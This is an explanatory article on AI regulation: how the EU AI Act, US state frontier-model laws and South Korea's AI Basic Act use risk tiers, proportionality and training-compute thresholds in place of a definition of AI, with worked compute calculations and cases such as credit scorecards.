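# Proportionality as a substitute for definitions in AI safety rules

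## Why AI is hard to define in law, and what rule-makers do instead

In AI safety rules, proportionality means matching a rule's requirements to the risk it addresses. Lawmakers and AI companies rely on it partly because they need rules for things they cannot define well. "Artificial intelligence" covers chess programs, face recognition and chatbots that write software. "Frontier model" usually means a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time, so the models it covers change as new ones are released. A rule still needs some way to determine whom it binds and what they must do.

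The drafters of the European Union's AI Act (2024), of the state laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois, and of the leading AI companies' own safety policies have all met this difficulty, and they have mostly gone around it. Many of their rules depend on a proxy: a measurable quantity that takes the place of the thing the drafters care about, such as computing power in place of danger. Others depend on what a model can do, on what people use it for, or on a general duty to take proportionate measures. (EU courts apply a separate principle of proportionality to legislation itself, which limits how far the EU may go in pursuing its aims.)

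### Two ways for a definition to fail

A legal definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases outside the law's purpose, and under-inclusive if it misses cases within it. Definitions of AI have both faults. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the legal scholar Jonas Schuett (2019) collected definitions from computer scientists, lawyers and governments and checked them against the requirements of legislation. Many of them define AI by its pursuit of goals. Such a definition covers game-playing programs, which often achieve their goals very well but don't need a safety law. If the definition also requires success at those goals, it leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, even though that failure is what makes the car dangerous.

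Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. Drafters who loosen the wording to cover the bad car will usually cover more harmless programs too. The use of the term "AI" also shifts over time. John McCarthy, who helped introduce the term in 1955, complained that people stop calling a technique AI as soon as it works.

### The AI Act's definition

Article 3(1) of the AI Act is the gateway to the Act's rules on AI systems. A company whose software does not meet the definition has no duties under those rules, whatever its customers do with the software. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which the EU's executive published in February of that year and formally adopted in July, divide the definition into seven elements. An AI system

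1. is machine-based,
2. operates with some degree of autonomy,
3. may adapt after deployment,
4. pursues objectives, whether or not its developers have stated them,
5. infers from its input how to arrive at an output,
6. produces decisions, recommendations, predictions, content or similar outputs, and
7. can influence a physical or virtual environment through them.

Most elements of the Act's definition exclude very little. Ordinary software runs on machines, has objectives and produces outputs that have effects. A program that takes typed input and returns an answer by itself has enough autonomy, and the word "may" makes adaptation optional. Inference is therefore nearly the only element that distinguishes AI from other software. Recital 12, a passage in the Act's preamble, links inference to the ability to derive models or algorithms from data, and it excludes systems that run only on rules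 written by people.

Some cases are clear under the Commission's guidelines. A spam filter that learned from labelled e-mails is an AI system, but a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average is not. The guidelines also exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by a hand-written formula, which is odd because they list search among the techniques that do count. The Commission warned against applying the definition mechanically and said it could not offer an exhaustive list of what falls inside or outside it.

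### A credit score that may or may not be AI

The difficulty is practical for banks. A credit scorecard gives a loan applicant points for each band of income, each late payment and so on, and the total decides how risky the applicant looks. Many banks build their scorecards with logistic regression, a statistical method far older than the current wave of AI. It estimates the probability that a borrower will default as

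$$P(\text{default}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where $x$ is the applicant's data, $w$ a list of weights and $b$ a constant. A human chooses the form of the equation, and past loans determine only the values of $w$ and $b$. It is hard to say whether such a system has "inferred" anything, or whether a person wrote a rule and used data to fill in the numbers.

If the scorecard is not AI, none of the Act's heavy duties for high-risk uses apply to it. Annex III lists evaluating people's creditworthiness among those uses. The duties apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which includes the 2026 amendments.

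Paragraph 42 of the Commission's guidelines made the status of logistic regression less clear. It excludes systems that "accelerate and approximate traditional, well established optimisation methods" from the definition of AI, and gives linear and logistic regression as examples. This can be read as excluding logistic regression itself. On that reading, the legal blog Data Protection Report expected in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) that many credit and insurance systems would fall outside the high-risk rules, though it cautioned that authorities and courts might not follow the guidelines, which are not binding. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, argued instead in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the exclusion covers regression only as an aid to optimisation, and that a regression model used to make decisions about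 people remains within the definition.

ICCL also found a contradiction. Under Recital 12, a capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing, but under paragraph 42, the excluded methods can infer without going beyond it. The Commission treated long-established use as one sign that a method is basic, and ICCL reasonably objected that a method's age has no bearing on what it does.

A dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression held up the guidelines, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, has said that it and other financial firms helped move the Commission towards a narrower reading, but that the status of long-established statistical models is still open to interpretation. The July 2025 version of the guidelines kept the sentences that ICCL had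 attacked. That November, four banking supervisors wrote in *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) that there was "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression counts as an AI system. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) repeat the definition and refer readers to the earlier guidelines for its meaning.

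An experiment shows how thin the line between AI and other software can get. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), by Poretschkin and Tabea Naeven, grades systems by how much data shape the route from input to output. At level 0, people write the whole rule. At level 1, data set the numbers in a fixed formula, and at level 2 they also choose among options that people have listed. At level 3, data build the structure of the rule, and at level 4, which includes large language models, they also determine the features the system uses. Poretschkin and Naeven then built two scorecards from the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, both based on logistic regression. An algorithm picked the variables and set the bands (where one income bracket ends and the next begins) for the first, and a person did both by hand for the second.

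The first scorecard was classed as level 3 and the second as level 1, but they separated good borrowers from bad almost equally well, scoring 0.8517 and 0.8502 on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two methods produced the same bands for one variable, the number of payments between 30 and 59 days late, with points that differed by at most one. Yet Poretschkin and Naeven concluded that level 3 is AI under the Act and that the status of levels 1 and 2 is unclear. Two banks could therefore treat the same applicant almost identically, while only one of them would be sure that it had the duties of a high-risk provider.

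### Regulating the sources of risk instead

Before the Act took its final form, Schuett concluded that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to define the scope of their rules. He drew six requirements for a legal definition from EU and US law and from good legislative practice. A definition should not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, easy for officials to apply, and able to survive technical change. He judged that existing definitions of AI fail the first three requirements, are doubtful on the next two, and meet only the last, though he acknowledged that such grading is subjective.

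Schuett's alternative starts from the reason for wanting a definition. If the reason is concern about a particular risk, the law can name what causes that risk. Schuett sorted the causes into how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do. None of these is enough alone. An industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects, for example, but no one would regulate them alike. Combining the causes makes a rule more precise. It could apply, for instance, to face recognition for law enforcement built with supervised learning (training on labelled examples). A court can decide whether a system fits that description without deciding whether it is intelligent.

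Schuett answered the objection that courts deal with vague words all the time by arguing that some words are vaguer than others and that "AI" is among the vaguest. Leaving the word to judges would only shift the problem of defining it to them.

He thought that the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act already worked much as he proposed. The draft defined AI, but he called the term an "empty shell" because the rules' scope depended on two annexes, one listing techniques and the other listing high-risk uses. Critics said the list of techniques would cover a great deal of conventional software, and one compromise text named logistic regression as a form of machine learning. The negotiators removed that list but kept the list of uses. The final Act therefore relies on the word "infers" to distinguish AI from other software, and the scorecards show that its definition of AI now has substance.

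Experience with the final text otherwise supports Schuett. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) says that the Commission's latest explanations might make it easier to tell whether a bank is using a system for a high-risk purpose, but that the difficulty is often in the earlier step of deciding whether the system is AI.

Regulating by risk does not remove the vagueness, because "high risk" is no clearer than "artificial intelligence". The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the harms include harm to fundamental rights. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, pointed out that the Commission has never presented a method for calculating risk, and it is not obvious how to quantify the severity of an unfair trial. Companies may also take a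 system out of the high-risk class if they judge that it poses no significant risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall warned of "risk hacking", in which a firm picks the method of measurement that puts its system in a lower risk class.

The term "frontier" is also hard to define. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, described frontier models as the most capable foundation models (large models on which developers build many different applications). It named eight examples from March 2025 but gave no test for whether another model qualifies. Schuett saw a similar problem with artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system at or above human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He doubted that any definition of such generality would be precise enough for law, and suggested that lawmakers name narrower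 abilities, such as a system's ability to improve itself repeatedly.

"High risk" and "frontier" are also vague terms, but lawmakers can replace the first with a list of uses and the second with a threshold number of arithmetic operations. They cannot do the same for "intelligence", because no one agrees on what to count. A list may still leave out a dangerous use, and a threshold may cover a harmless model, so part of the definition problem remains, though in a form that people can check.

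### The speed limit and the careful driver

This exchange reflects an old choice in drafting laws, between bright-line rules and standards. A bright-line rule, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, is a simple test set in advance for deciding each case. A standard, such as "drive safely," is a general instruction whose content police and courts work out case by case.

The speed limit is easy to follow and enforce, but it gives the wrong result in some cases. It catches a driver who does 70 on an empty road in perfect weather and lets through one who does 60 in fog. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) remark in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on the draft California report, that choosing 65 and not 66 is somewhat arbitrary, and that governments set such limits anyway. The standard "drive safely" would cover the driver in the fog, but that driver learns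 what "safely" meant only afterwards, from someone else, and a cautious driver may go 40 to be sure of complying.

People subject to a standard may also set their own limit without disclosing it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, described how this happened after the Commission insisted that makers of medical devices reduce risks "as far as possible" regardless of cost. The bodies that certify devices reported that nobody knew when a maker could stop reducing risks. Some consultants told their clients to put the economic analysis in a separate document. Makers kept weighing cost against safety, but the regulator could no longer see them doing so.

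Most AI laws combine bright-line rules with case-by-case judgment. The AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, which is close to a bright-line rule. For recruitment tools, the test in the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 is whether the tool "materially influences" a decision about a person, and DLA Piper expects borderline tools to need case-by-case analysis.

### Coverage and stringency

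A definition in a regulatory law often does two jobs at once. It fixes coverage, meaning which models, systems or companies the law applies to. It may also fix stringency, meaning how much the law requires of them. The burden on a system $x$ is then roughly

$$D(x) = C(x) \times S(x)$$

where $C$ is 1 for a covered system and 0 for any other, and $S$ is the weight of the duties. If a law has only one level of duty, $S$ is the same for everyone and the whole burden depends on $C$. The definition then has to be very good, because the maker of every harmless program that slips in bears the full load.

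Scaling lets $S$ vary, which makes over-inclusion much less of a problem. The spam filter is an AI system under the AI Act, so $C$ is 1. But the Commission says the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act, and calling the filter "AI" puts almost no burden on its maker. Arnold and Bernardo made a similar point to the California group. They wrote that legislators too often get stuck on whether a threshold is too burdensome for some class of company, when giving that class lighter duties, such as reporting without testing, would work better than changing the threshold.

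Scaling does not fix under-inclusion, because where $C$ is 0 the product is 0, however large $S$ would have been. On the narrow reading of the guidelines, the hand-built scorecard is in this position. Its use is on the high-risk list, but the list never comes into play. A legislature could try setting $C$ to 1 for all software and leaving everything to $S$. Every firm with a spreadsheet would then have to work out its own level of duty, and the point at which $S$ first rises above zero would become a new coverage line, with its own disputes. Scaling can replace definitions fairly well for setting stringency, and it can reduce the burden of over-inclusion, but some line around the covered class remains.

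### Five devices and three tests

Rule-makers use five main devices to scale duties. A compute threshold attaches a legal duty or presumption to a model once its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, passes a set figure. An entity threshold depends on the developer, not the model, and may use annual revenue or research spending. Under a capability trigger, a developer must put specified safeguards in place once a model has, or may have, a described ability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Risk tiers sort systems by use, so that credit scoring carries heavier duties than spam filtering. Under a proportionality clause, the company or the regulator must match effort to risk, size or complexity, without a set number or list.

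Thresholds that track danger more closely tend to rely on things that are harder to measure. Arnold and Bernardo judged that a model's tested capabilities indicate risk better than its training compute does, but that compute is easier to define and measure. Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and urged lawmakers to provide ways of changing both the figures and what is measured.

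Three tests show how well a legal device can replace a definition. The first is whether a firm can know in advance how the rule applies to it. The second is whether the firm can avoid the rule by rearranging its affairs. Arnold and Bernardo include both among their criteria for a good threshold, calling them clarity and resilience to circumvention. The third is who decides the unclear cases, since whoever answers a question the drafters left open gains power.

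The AI Act's definition of an AI system works badly for scorecards in three ways. A bank with a level 1 scorecard cannot be sure whether it has an AI system. A bank with a level 3 scorecard could bring it down to level 1 by having its analysts draw the bands and choose the variables by hand, and in Poretschkin and Naeven's test the two levels differed in accuracy by only 0.0015. The bank first judges for itself whether its scorecard is an AI system, but a national market surveillance authority may disagree. The Commission's guidelines bind neither of them, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what "infers" means in the definition.

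## How compute thresholds are counted and what they trigger

Lawmakers who use a compute threshold can set a number instead of deciding what "infers" means. The EU's main threshold is $10^{25}$ operations. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea use $10^{26}$, ten times as many. The numbers are exact, but developers can count the same training run in different ways. Passing the threshold also brings much more work under some laws than under others.

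Compute thresholds are usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, measured in operations per second, corresponds to the car's speed. Summaries of these laws sometimes mistakenly give the thresholds "per second".

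### Where the estimate comes from

For large language models, developers commonly estimate training compute with a short formula:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) that the model uses for each token, and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes during training.

The 6 is the number of operations the computer performs for each parameter and token. To make a prediction, it multiplies an incoming value by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to reduce the error in that prediction. It uses two operations to calculate how the error depends on the incoming value, so that it can pass a correction to earlier layers, and two more to calculate how the error depends on the parameter, so that it can adjust the parameter.

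Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token. A model with 2 trillion parameters may send each token through 400 billion of them, in which case $N$ is 400 billion. If the developer trains on the same data twice, $D$ doubles. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, including the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text.

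Suppose that a developer trains a model with $N = 4 \times 10^{11}$ on 15 trillion tokens, so that $D = 1.5 \times 10^{13}$. Then

$$C \approx 6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

The model is above the EU's threshold and has used a little over a third of the compute that California's requires.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculated that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI training, performs about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations in a week at full speed. The example run would therefore need about 19,000 A100s for ten weeks. Real training runs fall well short of full speed because chips wait for data and for each other. At 40% of full speed, the developer would need about 47,000 chips for the same ten weeks.

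The two methods can give different totals. To save memory, some developers discard intermediate results and calculate them again during the backward pass. Recalculating all of them brings the count to eight operations per parameter per token, and the example run's total to $4.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The chips perform these extra operations, but the model learns nothing more from them. California's statute has no formula for counting compute and no rule on repeated operations.

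Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, acknowledged that developers had no standard method for counting compute and that this could be a problem in law. They recommended guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, but did not think the details were critical, because the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a factor of two equals six months of growth, and the whole gap between the EU's threshold and California's equals about 20 months. This is a good answer for a legislature choosing a threshold, but it does not help a company whose model comes out at $9 \times 10^{25}$ by one method and $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ by the other. In practice, the company itself first decides whether its model crosses the threshold, because it holds the training records.

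### Adding fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The example covers only pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

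Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. California's *SB 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also counts any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The New York and Illinois laws use the same words, and the pending federal bill changes only "material modifications" to "substantial modification". An outsider's estimate can therefore be below $10^{26}$ when the model's legal total is above it.

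Under Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, the count includes all the compute a developer uses before deployment to improve a model's capabilities, such as for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by a model). The American laws do not mention synthetic data. If the developer in the example used its model to write a trillion tokens, it would perform about $8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or 2% of the pre-training run, so counting synthetic data will rarely change whether a model crosses a threshold unless the developer generates far more.

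South Korea's rule is less detailed. The draft decree used "cumulative computation used for learning", as translated in Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, to determine which systems it covered. "Cumulative" suggests that more than one stage of training counts, but it is unclear from the phrase which ones.

Reinforcement learning can make up a large share of the total. A model takes about $2N$ operations to produce a token and about $6N$ to learn from it, or $8N$ in all. The developer in the example is $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP short of California's threshold and would reach it with 20 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, somewhat more than the 15 trillion used in pre-training.

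Heim and Koessler argued against counting these later stages. They wrote that the evidence that more compute makes better models concerned pre-training, so no one had shown that the combined total predicts anything. Fine-tuning also added little, usually about 1% of pre-training compute and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Adding 14% would raise the example only from $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ to $4.1 \times 10^{25}$. They also thought it impractical to measure compute again after each fine-tuning, since many companies may fine-tune the same model.

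The point about size has weakened the most since they made it, because developers have begun to train "reasoning" models with very long reinforcement-learning runs. A law that ignored those runs would now miss a growing part of training. Their first point still has some force, though it also counts against using pre-training compute alone. They cited estimates that post-training techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If a developer gets such a gain with 1% more compute, neither way of counting will reflect it. Lawmakers have partly addressed the practical objection. The American laws refer to modifications "the developer applies", and the EU has a separate test for companies that modify someone else's model.

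### The EU's steps from $10^{23}$ to $10^{25}$

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act does not quantify "wide range". In July 2025 the Commission published an indicative test in guidelines separate from those on the definition of an AI system. Under this test, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text.

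The figure is consistent with the Act's preamble, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. With $N = 10^9$, the formula gives $10^{23}$ FLOP at about 17 trillion tokens. The test is only indicative, so a model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it does a single narrow job, such as transcribing speech, and a model below it may still be general-purpose if it is versatile enough. The definition of "general-purpose" therefore still matters, but now mainly for unusual models.

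The duties at this first step are fairly light. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, summarises them as technical documentation and a copyright policy. They have applied since August 2025 and clearly cover the example model, whose compute is 360 times the indicative figure.

The second step is at $10^{25}$ FLOP. Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model above this line has "high-impact capabilities", the Act's main test for systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The presumption holds unless the provider rebuts it, and the Commission can also designate models below the line. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate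 systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

Many companies build on a model that another company has trained. If every one of them became its provider, a firm that fine-tuned a chatbot on its own customer e-mails would take on a model developer's duties. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines therefore treat a company that modifies a model as a provider only if it uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original. For the example model the line is

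$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 3.6 \times 10^{25} = 1.2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

A firm that fine-tunes the example model with 1% of its original compute uses $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. That would pass the $10^{23}$ test if the firm were training a model from scratch, but for a modification it is far below one third of the original compute, so the firm does not become a provider. If the firm used $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, it would become the provider of a model with systemic risk.

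Many developers do not publish how much compute they used, so a company modifying a model may not know the original figure. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the guidelines substitute the relevant legal threshold. For an original with systemic risk, the cutoff for becoming a provider is then one third of $10^{25}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, it is one third of $10^{23}$ FLOP. In the example, the cutoff is therefore almost four times as high for a company that knows the original figure as for one that does not.

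Because the test is a fraction of the original model's training compute, the allowance grows with that compute. A company could add almost $10^{26}$ FLOP to a model trained with $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and still not be a provider. The Commission's test measures how much of the finished model is new work, which is a sensible way to decide who should document it but a weaker guide to whether the new work is dangerous.

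The American statutes have no such fraction. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is someone who trains a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. This suggests that a company must use the compute itself, and that fine-tuning another company's $10^{26}$ model is not enough. The Illinois law and the federal bill omit that phrase, so they are less clear on this point.

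### The same number in five laws

The figure of $10^{26}$ comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. California's legislature used it in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The state later used the same figure in SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. New York amended its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* to match California's law after Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original was not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

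Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. In Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

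In the table, "large" developers are those that also pass a test of revenue or spending.

| Law | Compute line | What counts | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations | Original run, plus the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | All: publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large: publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments | 1 January 2026 |
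| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same | Same | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also file a disclosure statement with the state | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same | Same | As in New York. Large: also hire an independent auditor every year | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least $10^{26}$ floating-point operations, together with other criteria | Cumulative training compute | Manage risks over the system's life cycle; protect users; report to the government | 22 January 2026 |
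| United States, FRONTIER Act | More than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations | As in California, with "substantial" in place of "material" modifications | All: publish a report with each new model; report incidents within 72 hours. Large: framework, yearly audit and registration. Largest: continuing assessment by a licensed outside body | Pending; framework and audit due a year after enactment at the earliest |

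All four American texts count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, while the EU's threshold refers only to floating-point operations. Floating-point operations dominate AI training today, but Heim and Koessler noted that this could change and preferred to refer to operations of any kind.

The three state laws are so similar that a developer can do one calculation for all of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result in effect a national standard, because developers will offer their most advanced models in these states as well as everywhere else.

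South Korea also uses a threshold of $10^{26}$, but only as one of several criteria. According to the US government's International Trade Administration, a system must also use state-of-the-art technology and potentially have a broad impact on fundamental rights. ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the system must meet all the criteria together. A Korean developer can therefore pass $10^{26}$ and have no obligations under these rules. In California, any foundation model above the threshold is a frontier model, even if it is harmless or out of date. The EU's rule is between the two, since compute creates a presumption that a provider can contest.

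The Korean duties also cover more of a company's operations than the basic American ones. They include a risk management plan and measures to protect users throughout the system's life, with reports on them, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

In the American states, passing $10^{26}$ FLOP triggers only limited duties unless the developer also has high revenue. Suppose a start-up with little revenue trains a model with $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Under SB 53 it must publish a report on release, giving its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if one poses an imminent danger to life, and it must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.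 It need not publish a safety framework or summaries of its risk assessments, which SB 53 requires only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's civil penalties also apply only to these large developers.

CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only models from companies above the revenue threshold. The statute's basic duties don't depend on revenue, though the description is nearly accurate in practice. In the EU, a start-up with a model above SB 53's compute threshold would have to evaluate the model and mitigate systemic risks whatever its revenue. A model trained with less than a tenth as much compute would already have triggered those duties.

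Raising the threshold tenfold also greatly reduces the number of models covered. As of May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above $10^{26}$ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$. The EU's presumption would apply to all eighteen or so, and the state threshold to three. Both counts are probably low, because developers rarely publish enough about their newest models for outsiders to estimate the compute used.

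### Compute as a first filter

The case for using compute in law begins with empirical scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss (the error in its predictions) falls fairly predictably as developers add training compute, along with parameters and data. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler argued that a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it, and that more people will rely on it, so its failures will matter more.

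Particular abilities are harder to predict than loss. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* places the jump in scores at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP of training compute. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way tests score partly correct answers. Whether or not they are right, a regulator cannot tell what a model can do from its training compute alone.

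Heim and Koessler based much of their case for compute thresholds on practical advantages. A developer can calculate training compute cheaply before training begins. For the example model, with 400 billion active parameters, staying below $10^{26}$ FLOP means training on at most about 41 trillion tokens. The developer can therefore arrange its legal work while it is still ordering chips. Few other tests of danger allow this, since no one can test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. Later reinforcement learning makes the forecast less certain, because a developer may decide on it only after seeing how the model performs.

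Outsiders can also check the figure. A company that rents out data centres knows how many chips a customer used and for how long. Without seeing the customer's data or code, it can work out the maximum number of operations those chips could have performed. To estimate how many went into training, it would also need to know how efficiently the chips ran and how much of their time was spent on training rather than serving users. A regulator can compare the company's record with the developer's own number, but it has no similar record for checking a developer's opinion that its model is safe.

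Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers. A university group that trains a model with $10^{22}$ FLOP uses one ten-thousandth of California's threshold and can tell without legal advice that it is below it. The developers above the threshold are mostly those that can afford to test their models. This holds only while large training runs remain expensive, and Heim and Koessler expected cheaper computing to bring smaller developers over the threshold in time.

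California's legislature adopted much of this reasoning. Under SB 53, when the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider how easily developers can tell, before training or releasing a model, whether the law will cover them. It must also consider how complex the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. A test of a model's abilities would do worse than a compute threshold on all of these points.

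Heim and Koessler wanted lawmakers to use compute as an initial filter that selects models for a closer look. Like Arnold and Bernardo, they did not think compute was the best measure of danger, but they considered risk estimates and capability tests too hard to produce early enough. The number of users helps predict how far a failure would spread, but no one knows it before release. With this filter, regulators would learn which companies were training very large models, and those companies would have to spend money on understanding the risks. The results of that work, including capability tests, would determine which safeguards a model needs.

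Heim and Koessler's argument depends on using compute thresholds only as a filter to select models for testing, not to decide which safeguards they need. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, had argued in 2024 that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds might soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accepted that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to what the thresholds are for. If a filter selects a harmless model, its developer does some unnecessary testing. If the threshold also determined the safeguards, the developer of a harmless model might have to restrict it for no reason, while the developer of a dangerous model trained with slightly less compute could release it freely. Their reply is much weaker on dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because a filter can still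 miss them.

Most current rules do not prescribe particular safeguards for particular amounts of compute. SB 53 requires a large developer above $10^{26}$ to explain how it sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests for those capabilities and applies safeguards based on the results. The EU requires mitigation above $10^{25}$, but what a provider must do depends on the systemic risks it finds.

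Security is a partial exception, because Article 55 requires adequate protection for every model with systemic risk, whatever the provider's tests show. Heim and Koessler accepted such precautions on the condition that a developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Under the AI Act, even a provider with good test results has to persuade the Commission that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class before the duty ends.

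## Where compute thresholds miss their target and how they can be avoided

A filter based on training compute works only if the most capable models are above the threshold. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, some of them at the frontier, used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Under SB 53 such a model is not a "frontier model", however capable it is, so Anthropic can release it without the report that the law requires for frontier models.

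McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and no counting method. The statement could describe a model trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, just below California's threshold, or one trained with $10^{25}$, a tenth of the threshold. If McCandlish counted only pre-training, some of these models could still exceed the legal threshold, because SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The word "most" also allows for a Claude model above $10^{26}$, and one such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer.

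Public estimates of training compute leave it unclear which models the thresholds cover. In May 2026, CSIS found three models above California's threshold of $10^{26}$ in Epoch AI's data, all from 2025. If newer Claude models perform better with less compute, the threshold covers some ageing models but misses some of the best current ones. The number of models above the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ is also uncertain. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) found around 20 in Epoch's data at the end of 2024, slightly more than CSIS found almost a year and a half later. The number of models ever trained above a threshold cannot fall, so the difference must come from how people estimate the compute or choose which models to count.

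### How ability comes apart from compute

The compute needed for a given level of performance falls as algorithms improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If the requirement starts at $C_0$ and halves every $h$ months, then after $t$ months it is

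$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

President Biden's executive order set the $10^{26}$ line in October 2023. With $h = 8$, a developer in December 2026, 38 months later, could match a $10^{26}$ FLOP model from October 2023 with about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is below even the EU's line. The figure is $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ at the slow end of the range and $5 \times 10^{23}$ at the fast end. All three are extrapolations because the data stop in 2023, but even the highest is far below California's threshold.

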